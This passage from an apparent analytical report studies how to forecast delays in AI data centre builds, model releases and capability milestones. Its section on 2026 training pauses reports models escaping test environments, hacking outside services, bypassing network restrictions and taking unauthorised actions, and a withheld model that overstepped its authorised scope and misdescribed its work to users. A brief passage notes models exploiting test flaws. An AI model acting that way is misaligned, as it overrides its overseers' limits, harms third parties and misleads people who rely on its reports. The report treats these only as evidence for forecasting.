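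The slip ratio is high because the plan was extraordinarily ambitious, not because DataOne builds slowly. Knuhtsen and colleagues call 10 or 11 months very fast by the industry's standards and congratulate both companies. In June 2026, 15 months after the announcement, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that the site's delays were persisting.

### Forecasting from comparable projects

DataOne's plan was open to doubt on the day it was published, even without satellite images. The company had never built a data centre in the United States. It proposed to finish the first phase about as fast as xAI had completed Colossus 1, although xAI had the advantage of starting with an existing warehouse.

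This way of thinking goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), they argued that people who forecast from the details of a case give too little weight to how similar cases turned out. To correct this, they proposed that the forecaster pick a class of comparable cases, find out how their results were distributed, and make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then moves that estimate towards the class average, making a larger adjustment if such estimates have been less reliable.

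Kahneman later described working in a group that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members, himself included, expected to finish in one and a half to two and a half years. He asked one member, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Despite knowing this, he had given an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. The group took eight years to finish.

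Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for planners. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes three steps: choose a reference class of past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. The class should be large enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough for its members to be comparable. Flyvbjerg thought estimates were wrong partly because planners are optimistic and partly because promoters sometimes skew them to win approval. A reference class corrects for both, since the forecaster doesn't need to know why earlier plans were wrong.

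The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. It advised railway planners to add 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The same arithmetic works for time. Suppose ten finished data centres had slip ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0. The median is 1.35, so a new site with a 20-month plan has an even chance of opening within 27 months. Eight of the ten had ratios of 1.8 or less, so the site has an 80% chance of opening within 36 months.

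The most useful public reference class for large AI sites is Epoch AI's set of American campuses, which includes projects by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI records when construction began, when the first part of the site started to operate, and when the whole facility reached 1 GW. It dates the start of construction from visible land clearing or building work. If there is no direct evidence of operation, it estimates that operation began 150 days after a roof was completed, or later if cooling or power equipment was still missing.

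Epoch AI's figure of under two years from empty land to operation is a reasonable starting point for a big new campus. However, each date in the class is the earliest by which Epoch AI expects a site to have reached the milestone, and some dates are based on permits, which only describe plans. A campus may also have passed 1 GW some time before a new document or image shows it. Some companies count a site as operational when it first has power, and others when its first computers are working.

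Durations have to be measured from the same starting point for every project. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the time from buying land to delivering a data centre can exceed four years. Currence gives 12 to 18 months as typical for construction alone. An analyst who divides a duration measured from land purchase by a planned duration measured from the start of construction will find a large delay even if the project finished on time.

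The sites in Epoch AI's class are also mostly for companies with a great deal of money and experience. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in *The Week*, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that first-time developers were building almost half of the American pipeline. Epoch AI's build times are probably too short for first-time developers.

### Projects that are not finished yet

Kahneman's colleague remembered the groups that had failed, but many records of past projects leave out failed projects. A sample of only finished data centres includes too many that were built quickly, because the slowest are still under construction and the cancelled ones will never be finished.

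Suppose the class also includes five unfinished sites, each already at 1.7 times its planned duration. Their final ratios are unknown but will be at least 1.7. Only seven of the ten finished sites above have ratios below 1.7, and the median of 15 sites is the eighth, so the median rises from 1.35 to at least 1.7. The forecast for the 20-month plan rises from 27 months to at least 34. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study. They use a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, which treats each unfinished duration as a minimum instead of discarding it. The method also works for buildings, but cancelled projects need a separate category.

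The 11 GW in SynMax's database show how large the effect can be. Half of that capacity was finished by 30 June 2026, and someone who looked only at the finished projects would have concluded that data centres open roughly on time.

### SynMax marks its own forecasts

SynMax watches 886 campuses with weekly satellite images. It records when developers clear the land, put up the first structures and complete construction. It compares each site with the fastest, average and slowest past builds to give every project an earliest, a median and a latest date. The method amounts to reference-class forecasting that SynMax updates as construction progresses.

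To test it, SynMax went back to its forecasts of 8 September 2025. That set of forecasts is a vintage, a dated copy kept unchanged so that it can be scored later. SynMax's partner IIR Energy listed 168 projects, with the 11 GW mentioned above, as due by 30 June 2026. SynMax compared those promised dates with its own:

| Promised date | Projects | Capacity | Projects that missed the date | Average shift |
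|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 11 | 282 days |
| Between its earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 31 | 106 days |
| Before its median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66 | 192 days |

The first row is the strongest result. Projects promised for a date earlier than SynMax thought physically possible almost always missed it, with one exception, a 30 MW facility. The second row also looks sensible. If SynMax's dates are well calibrated, the chance of a miss should be close to 100% for projects promised at its earliest date and 50% for those promised at its median date, so about three quarters of the projects promised between those dates should be late. The actual share was 79%.

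However, the rows do not add up as labelled. Projects promised before the median date include those promised before the earliest date and those promised between the two dates, so the third row should contain 12 + 39 = 51 projects, not 100. The rows cannot be separate groups either, because their capacities sum to 13 GW and the whole list has only 11 GW. SynMax describes accuracy "at the median" as near 50%, but the figure it gives there is 69% of capacity. It also says 10 GW came online across the market, including 5.3 GW from projects added to the database after September 2025, but that 5.3 GW and the 5.5 GW delivered on time add up to 10.8 GW. Rounding or a badly worded label may explain some of this, but a buyer should still ask for the list of projects.

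Taken at face value, these figures give the two rates that the first section used for rain forecasts. If SynMax had warned only about the 12 projects in the first row, it would have caught about 40% of the late capacity and raised false alarms about less than 1% of the on-time capacity. If it had warned about all 100 projects in the third row, it would have caught about 95% of the late capacity but raised false alarms about 42% of the on-time capacity. A bank deciding whether to refuse a loan might want the narrower rule, while a government deciding where to send an inspector might want the broader one.

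The warnings for projects due at the end of June gave a good lead time of almost ten months. But SynMax chose which vintage of forecasts to test, scored them itself and sells the product being tested. IIR Energy, which supplied the promised dates, is its business partner. The average shifts also call for caution, because part of the 282-day average presumably depends on developers' newer promised dates, which may slip as well. A project due after late September 2025 that slips by 282 days opens after June 2026.

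SynMax forecasts when construction will finish, not when a site will have power. It argues that the two dates are usually close, and it has added drones with thermal cameras to check whether finished buildings are running.

SynMax also reports another result of the test, but only to show that static databases miss projects. An analyst who believed every promise in September 2025 would have forecast 11 GW by June, and about 10 GW arrived. That forecast would have been nearly right because projects missing from the list made up for the late ones. An analyst who knew that half of the listed capacity would be late, and so forecast 5.5 GW for the whole market, would have been much further off.

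### Was half of 2026's capacity late?

That distinction was behind a public argument in 2026 about how much American capacity would come online that year. In April the press reported that half of the data centres planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. The figures came from Sightline Climate, a research firm, which expected roughly 12 GW to come online in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Currence later published similar figures, with 16 GW scheduled, 5 GW under construction, and 30–50% likely to be late. Given the similarity, the two may share data, so Currence's estimate should not count as independent confirmation.

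SynMax told the *Financial Times* that almost 40% of the American projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports SynMax's findings for two sites linked to OpenAI. In Shackelford County, Texas, developers are building a 1.4 GW campus of ten buildings for Oracle, which will equip it for OpenAI. Delivery was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots, only one of which showed signs of building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic. It also saw only one building under construction at a 1.2 GW site in Milam County. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all denied that the work was behind schedule.

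In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues replied to the claim that half the capacity was late, addressing Sightline's figures but not SynMax's. They argued that the count of 5 GW under construction was far too low, because two hyperscalers alone were building more than that for themselves. They also argued that most of the "delayed" capacity had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. SemiAnalysis had already forecast that such projects would open in 2028 or later. Over six months, it had revised its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation, where a developer builds a site and rents it out.

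Knuhtsen and colleagues give persuasive examples. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but they found no work at the site and little on the company's website beyond a contact button. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, planned a 50 MW building for 2026 as the first phase of a 1.2 GW site. Some databases listed the whole 1.2 GW as due that year, so if the building were late, they would show 24 times as much delayed capacity as there was.

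Whether an analyst finds that half of capacity is late or hardly any depends largely on which projects are included in the total. In a hypothetical set of 100 projects, 60 are serious and have 100 MW each, and 40 are speculative and have 300 MW each. Six of the serious projects run late, and none of the speculative ones open on time. The late share is then 46% by number of projects and 70% by capacity, because the speculative projects are bigger. Among serious projects alone, it is 10%.

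The companies also counted different things as late:

| Company | What it started from | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | 12 GW expected in 2026 | capacity not yet under construction | reported as half delayed or cancelled |
| Currence | 16 GW scheduled for 2026 | capacity likely to be delayed | 30–50% |
| SynMax | US projects due in 2026 | projects at risk of running over three months late | almost 40% |
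| SemiAnalysis | its own forecast, without speculative sites | how far that forecast moved in six months | about 1% and under 5% |

SemiAnalysis is probably right that Sightline's figure reflects announcements more than construction. It proposes a useful filter, which counts a project as credible once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. But a forecast that has barely changed isn't necessarily accurate. SemiAnalysis says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave, which rents out computing, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. In June 2026 that date was still six months away, and the forecast had only matched CoreWeave's own guidance.

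SemiAnalysis's better evidence is the campus Core Scientific was building for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. Core Scientific first promised to begin deliveries by mid-2025, then postponed them to the end of the year, citing permits, a redesign for new Nvidia hardware and the weather. Images from 29 October 2025 showed several buildings without chillers. SemiAnalysis says it warned clients before CoreWeave reported its quarterly results. The warning gave investors time to sell, but it came only two months before the deadline. SemiAnalysis lists several such successes but hasn't published all its forecasts from a given period, including the misses, so SynMax's test, though untidy, remains the better public record.

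The objection about speculative projects also doesn't apply to SynMax's two Texas examples, which are large, well-funded sites with a customer waiting. Under Epoch AI's 150-day rule, a building at Shackelford that is to open by 31 December needs its roof by about 3 August, and in April developers had started only one of the ten buildings. In June Oracle scheduled the site's first customer deliveries for 2027, according to Converge Digest. If that date and the earlier one in the second half of 2026 refer to the same milestone, SynMax correctly identified the delay about two months before Oracle disclosed it. By September Oracle was reporting good progress at the site, which is consistent with being behind the first schedule but on time for the second.

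Raw counts of troubled projects don't settle the argument either. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean account of an October *Financial Times* report, reports that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or refused approval during the year. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects there were. The original forecasts for 2026 can be scored in January if the companies still have the lists they used in the spring.

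### Project Jupiter: how early was the warning?

Project Jupiter is a 2.45 GW campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with Oracle as its main tenant and OpenAI as the intended user. Signs of trouble were visible in permits and pipeline filings well before Oracle acknowledged any. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, the public schedule was for construction to begin in the last quarter of 2025 and operation in the last quarter of 2026. The campus was to run on its own gas turbines, in two separate plants.

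The first problem appeared in December 2025, when state regulators found that the two plants could emit as much as 521 and 388 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant that can emit 250 tons a year needs a stricter type of air permit, and the developers had asked for limits just below that, at 248.90 and 249.97 tons. In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. The same month, the State Land Office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and SemiAnalysis says it flagged a delay to its clients. The note was private, so its wording can't be checked, but it relied on public filings.

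Oracle's *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026) describes how Oracle changed the design in an application filed in April, replacing the turbines with cleaner fuel cells from Bloom Energy. The fuel cells still need gas, so any delay to the pipeline would now delay the project. The pipeline company had a contract to start supplying gas on 15 August 2026. In May the federal energy regulator, FERC, ruled out a quick approval and opened a full review, including a study of routes that avoid state land. SemiAnalysis then moved its forecast for first power from 2027 to 2029.

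In June Oracle told investors that deliveries to the customer in Doña Ana County would begin in the first half of 2027. In August the pipeline company postponed its own date to February 2027, as KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026) reported. By then the state had refused a second request to cross its land. Oracle said the project remained on schedule.

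On 10 September analysts asked Oracle's management about the New Mexico site. According to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's Chinese account of the call, they said construction was going well and the site would not affect revenue or profit guidance for the financial year ending in May 2027. Oracle had apparently counted on little income that year from the site, which was supposed to start delivering in the first half of 2027.

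Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party from obligations it cannot meet because of events outside its control. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, Oracle was staying in the project but wanted to be able to delay payments if the site missed its target date, which Wheatley gives as 2028. Oracle's shares fell by more than 3% that day, and the company again said it was on schedule.

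If SemiAnalysis's account is accurate, its clients had about five months' warning before the pipeline's date moved and six before the notice was reported. Anyone reading the state's permit letters could have had nine months' warning. Satellite images would have helped less, because the buildings went up. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that they were standing without power in early November. A method that forecasts when construction will finish could have shown parts of the site as nearly on time.

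How late Project Jupiter is depends on which target date is used. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, it has almost certainly missed its original target of operating in the last quarter. The slip ratio against that target will be about 1.6 if the first deliveries come in mid-2027, and more than 3 if they come in 2029. The 2028 date in Wheatley's account may be for the whole campus rather than the first building, so Oracle's claim to be on schedule could be true for one date but not another.

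Project Jupiter's air permit is still uncertain. The state Supreme Court lifted a stay on it in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). But Oracle revised the fuel cell plant again in October, and in November the developers and regulators asked to cancel a hearing set for 7 December. The developers also gave up their right to a decision by 23 November (Willis, *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*). The state has given no new date. A decision will probably come under the next governor, Deb Haaland, who has said she will pause large data centre development on her first day in office.

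Oracle has meanwhile looked for ways around the pipeline. Gentin (2026) reported in October that it was considering bringing in natural gas by truck (*Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). County commissioners are due to vote on 8 December on another option, a connection to the local electricity grid for late-stage construction, initial commissioning and emergency backup (KRWG, 2026, *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement*). If they approve it, Oracle may be able to start up some equipment before the gas arrives. SemiAnalysis's forecast of first power in 2029 could then be wrong, even if SemiAnalysis was right about the pipeline.

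## Why models are released late, and what a delay reveals

Outsiders can use commercial satellite images to spot delays in building a data centre. The images don't show whether a training run is late, so outsiders depend on developers' statements, leaks to the press and the lengths of earlier runs.

### What outsiders can learn about a training run

Developers sometimes describe a training run while it is under way. In November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted that Grok 4.8 had finished pre-training and was in reinforcement learning, and that its test results were starting to improve. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) points out that he published no scores.

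Outsiders often learn of a planned date only when it changes. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, nobody outside the company saw that date before Anthropic postponed it or will see when the run begins.

Knowing when one phase ends still leaves much of the schedule uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* summarises a 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the phases. Pre-training alone can take months and tens of thousands of chips. People then score the model's answers to help it improve, a step called fine-tuning, before internal tests and outside safety reviews. Amodei said the hardest parts were usually software development and making the models run faster. A company can't schedule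 that work as reliably as a fixed number of calculations.

For typical run lengths, the best public source is Epoch AI, which has estimates for 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Training time has grown by about 1.4 times a year, so it doubles roughly every two years. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months, probably in about 2027, because a longer run would waste an opportunity. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or it can wait and use better methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, the result depends on both choices:

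effective computing ∝ e^(g × start date) × length of run

For a fixed finish date, this is largest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. Epoch AI estimates that each year better methods multiply the value of computing by 3 and better hardware by 1.35. So *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

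The same formula shows why a late start doesn't always produce a late or weaker model. Suppose a developer plans an 8.6-month run, starts six weeks late and still finishes on the original date. The run is 16% shorter, but it uses methods and chips that are about 17% better, so the total falls by 1.5%. If the developer had planned a three-month run, the same late start would reduce the total by 37%. Both results assume that progress is smooth and that the developer can use all of it. The developer is less likely to manage that if it moves researchers to other work during the delay. Outsiders rarely know how long a run was meant to last, so they usually can't tell which case applies.

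### Promised and actual dates

For a few models, the public record is good enough to compare planned release dates with actual ones. Some of the planned dates come from developers, mostly in posts by Musk and by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and others come from leaks. The Verge reported in October 2024 that OpenAI would launch a model code-named Orion by December. OpenAI denied the report, then released Orion as GPT-4.5 the following February. The dates for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth come from a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2025.

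| Model | First date | Revised date | Outcome | Reported cause | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | end of 2024 | none | released 17 February 2025 | none given | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | December 2024 (leaked, denied) | "weeks" from 12 February 2025 | released 27 February 2025 | none given | 1.9, if the leak was right |
| GPT-5 | "months" from 12 February 2025 | "a few months" from 4 April 2025 | released 7 August 2025 | integration, computing capacity, chance to improve it | too vague to calculate |
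| Claude 3.5 Opus | 2024 | "at some point" | never released | none given | no finish date |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (leaked) | June, then autumn or later | never released | too little improvement | no finish date |
| Grok 5 | end of 2025 | first quarter of 2026, then early 2027 | unreleased on 10 November 2026 | none given | 3.5–4, forecast |
| Grok 4.8 | unknown | limited rollout in mid-November 2026 | in reinforcement learning on 10 November | software rewrite, data cleaning | no first date |
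| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | none | withheld; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | behaviour in tests | no finish date |

The early 2027 date for Grok 5 is an inference. Musk said on 10 November that the model should beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months", which implies it will exist by then.

These slip ratios are less reliable than those for buildings, because an outsider can see when construction starts but has to count a model's schedule from the day somebody published the release date. Musk gave the date for Grok 3 six months ahead, while The Verge reported the date for GPT-4.5 only about ten weeks before the end of December. The two models were late by similar amounts, 48 and 58 days, but GPT-4.5 has a much higher ratio because its date became public closer to the planned release. If OpenAI had set the December date a year in advance, the true ratio would be under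 1.2. Slippage in days is therefore the better measure for most models.

The table also can't be used to estimate how often models are late. Outsiders can see that a developer has missed a date only if the date was announced or leaked. Musk appears three times at least partly because he makes so many predictions in public. Leaks probably add to the bias, since employees have more reason to tell a reporter about a troubled model than about one that is on time. These eight models were chosen largely because something went wrong, so they are a poor reference class for forecasting delays at a secretive developer.

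### Chips, software and disappointing results

The launch of GPT-4.5 is an unusually clear example of a delay caused by a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI first offered the model only to ChatGPT customers paying $200 a month. Altman wrote that the company had wanted to include the $20 tier at launch but had run out of GPUs, and that it would add tens of thousands the following week. OpenAI had plainly finished the model, because some customers were already using it, and the $20 tier got access about a week after launch, when the new GPUs were due.

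That shortage limited how many people could use a model, but not how capable the model was. A late data centre can also postpone training, which would delay the capability. Outsiders find a training delay much harder to establish, because the developer may move the run to another site or assign more of its existing chips to the run.

Engineering trouble explains part of the delay to Grok 4.8. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quotes Musk as saying that the company had rewritten all its software for reinforcement learning and for running models, which "took some extra time", and had also needed to clean up a lot of its fine-tuning data. These are specific tasks in phases where one would expect them, and they reveal little about how capable the finished model will be. However, Musk also called the model "not yet incredible" and said it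 would fall short of Opus 5.5, and IBTimes UK notes that new software doesn't by itself make a model more accurate. Musk may therefore also have been waiting for better scores.

Meta's Behemoth is the best-documented case of a model delayed by disappointing results. Meta previewed it in April 2025, while it was still training, and claimed that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. A month later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. A shortage of chips or a software failure seems less likely to explain the delay. Meta released two smaller Llama 4 models on the day of the preview, so its software worked, and it never released Behemoth, despite having plenty of time to fix a technical fault.

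The cause of Claude 3.5 Opus's delay is best recorded as unknown. Anthropic had planned to release the model in 2024, but by November Amodei would say only that it was still coming. The Decoder connected the delay to reports that OpenAI and Google were also getting disappointing results. Amodei did not give that reason, and other companies' troubles are weak evidence about Anthropic's model.

A delay can also have several causes. When Altman postponed GPT-5 in April 2025, he said that OpenAI had found a way to make it much better than planned, that combining its parts had proved harder than expected, and that the company wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. An outsider who recorded only one cause for that delay would have left out the other two.

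### Delays in only one region

Legal delays are easier to identify because a company often releases the same model on time somewhere else. If Americans can already use a model, poor results are unlikely to explain why Europeans can't. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the British research organisation GovAI, compares EU and UK release dates with US dates for 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

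Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Unlike the table of missed promises, this dataset also includes releases that were not delayed or withheld, so its percentages measure how often companies delayed or withheld a release.

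The main legal obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. Its regulators enforced the laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models, which suggests that enforcement matters. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but this was a weak test because the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI came into force only in August 2025 and could not be enforced during the study.

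The size of a delay can depend on which product the analyst follows. Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus in the EU 71 days after the American launch, at a time when it was the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. European software developers could use the same model through Anthropic's API from the day of the American launch.

GovAI inferred the causes of delays from public sources, and companies that dislike a rule have some reason to blame it for a delay. Meta had by far the most delays, which affected about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI also measured delay relative to the United States, so its method can't detect a model that is late everywhere.

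GovAI found no delays in the EU or UK for models released publicly in the first five months of 2026. But some models went only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both its public Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

### The pauses of 2026 and GPT-6.1 Astra

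OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training twice in 2026 for safety or security reasons. News headlines made the pauses sound broader than they were.

| Developer | Period | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | two weeks, announced on 18 August | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | smaller-scale training and tests |
| Anthropic | several weeks in the summer | some training of unreleased models | most of the work had resumed by 1 September |
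| OpenAI | from after 20 September to 1 October | training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to January 2027 or later | the start of pre-training for its next model | smaller-scale research and development |

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restored the work one job at a time. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models meant for release. On 18 August, its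 largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving a model called Astra.

OpenAI was also cautious because it had decided on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might have reached Critical, a threshold for dangerous cyber capability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. Yet OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after saying that much of the work on it was still paused. An outside observer who knew about the pauses might well have forecast a later release, though the release date alone would have shown no sign of trouble.

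New safeguards can keep slowing a programme after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model use it checks. Safeguards like this can cause a small shortage of computing capacity, which outsiders may later mistake for a problem with construction or chip supply.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its training after two incidents that came to light in late July. In both, the models were being tested deliberately without their normal cyber safeguards. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) explains that in one case a third party's test environment was misconfigured and allowed internet access. In the other, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design but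 took actions it wasn't authorised to take.

OpenAI's second pause was broader and shorter. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused training, tests and tool use for all its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, after blocking internet access and setting teams of AI agents to look for ways out. The pause lasted at most 11 days. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters brief by Singh, dates the incident to 2 September, which would allow for a pause of up to four weeks. The 20 September date is more credible because it comes from an account of OpenAI's incident report, and the Reuters date may be missing a digit.

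Outsiders did not learn until 23 October that OpenAI had restarted its most advanced training, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For more than three weeks after the restart, anyone relying on public statements would have believed that training was still stopped. Outsiders also couldn't fully check the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems, had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

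While this pause was in force, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned October release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. OpenAI had recently built a test for the first fault. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on this test GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of attempts, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Either GPT-6.1 behaved worse than the model before it, or other tests revealed a problem that this one had missed.

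GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. If it is the October release under a new name, the delay was between 17 and 47 days, depending on which day in October OpenAI intended. If it is a different product, GPT-6.1 was cancelled rather than delayed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises professional work and lower running costs, which doesn't establish how closely GPT-6.2 Astra is related to GPT-6.1. A careful record would list the two separately, with a note about the gap.

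The most recent delay affects an earlier phase. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and do more work on aligning it with human values, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, a UA.News article relaying the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if this work isn't finished by January.

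Tech Trenches is sceptical of how Anthropic presented the delay. Anthropic disclosed it on 26 October as a risk to investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and after the listing presented it as an example of responsible leadership. The prospectus is still good evidence that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement there could have legal consequences. It is weaker evidence of the motive, and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough to start.

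### What a late release says about capability

Meta trained Behemoth and OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither company released its model. Behemoth was reportedly weaker than Meta wanted, while OpenAI did not trust Astra to stay within its instructions. A late release can therefore mean that a model is less capable than planned or that it is too capable to release under present safeguards, so a missed date alone does not show that the capability is late.

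Safety delays can leave a long gap between when a model gains a capability and when it is released. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. According to Tech Trenches, he wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. An observer who dated Mythos's capabilities by its release would have been four months late.

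An error of four months is large in this industry. Amodei says that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If the leading American developer holds back its best model for four months, the visible American lead over China shrinks by a third to two thirds, although neither side's capability has changed. The order of the American developers could even appear to reverse.

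The phase in which a delay occurs is often more informative than its length. When a developer holds back a finished model, its staff may still be able to use it, so the delay lengthens the gap between internal use and public release without postponing the capability. Delaying pre-training postpones the capability itself, although the effect on release dates may not be visible for a year. Anthropic put off its next training run and also postponed the launch of some finished models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse. UA.News reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one advanced model, so its staff had to wait too.

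Developers also have an incentive to describe a disappointing model as a dangerous one. Both descriptions can be true, because an assistant that exceeds its authority is a risk to the public and a product few businesses would want. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-6.1 is consistent with either. Actions that take substantial resources are more convincing than explanations, and Anthropic probably would not have transferred more than 100 employees just to hide bad test scores. The best evidence would be an independent test of the withheld model, but developers decide who can run one.

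## Capability milestones and the record of forecasting them

A model may gain a capability months before its release, so outsiders also try to estimate directly when capabilities emerge. They choose a milestone, such as a model completing a day's programming work without help, and use test results to forecast when models will reach it.

### What makes a milestone useful for warning

Outsiders need a milestone that they can date and that developers and models can't easily game. It should also come before the harm and be relevant to more than one way the harm could happen.

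A forecast of a capability milestone needs a precise definition of the milestone as well as a date. In 1984 a publisher released a book that named a computer program, Racter, as its author. The book was mostly whimsical nonsense, but anyone waiting for "the first book written by a computer" would have had to count it. A stricter definition might require an editor to accept the book without knowing who wrote it.

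Developers can train a model on problems like those in a test, and a model can exploit mistakes in the test. In both cases the score rises without a matching gain in the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Some milestones are convincing but come too late to give any warning. If an AI company no longer needed any human researchers, few people would doubt that AI could automate AI research, but the automation would already have happened.

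A milestone that bears on several dangers is useful to an analyst even if they guess wrong about which danger will come first. For example, a model that could keep track of a complicated project for a week might automate research, and it might also carry out a long cyberattack.

### Mapping how milestones depend on each other

In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for finding such milestones. The title refers to the birds miners took underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people.

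Cremer and Whittlestone's method begins with expert elicitation, a structured process in which analysts ask experts which milestones they expect on the way to some major development. The experts then draw a causal map together, with an arrow from each milestone to any other that it would help to bring about. Cremer and Whittlestone call a milestone that underpins several others a canary. They first tried the method on high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across a very wide range of work.

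Suppose the experts' map has arrows from "keeps track of a project for a week" to "runs a research experiment alone", "carries out a long cyberattack" and "manages a supply chain". Suppose also that "wins a mathematics competition" has only one arrow, to "proves new theorems". Keeping track of a project for a week would then be the canary because it has more arrows leading from it, even if the competition win attracted more press coverage.

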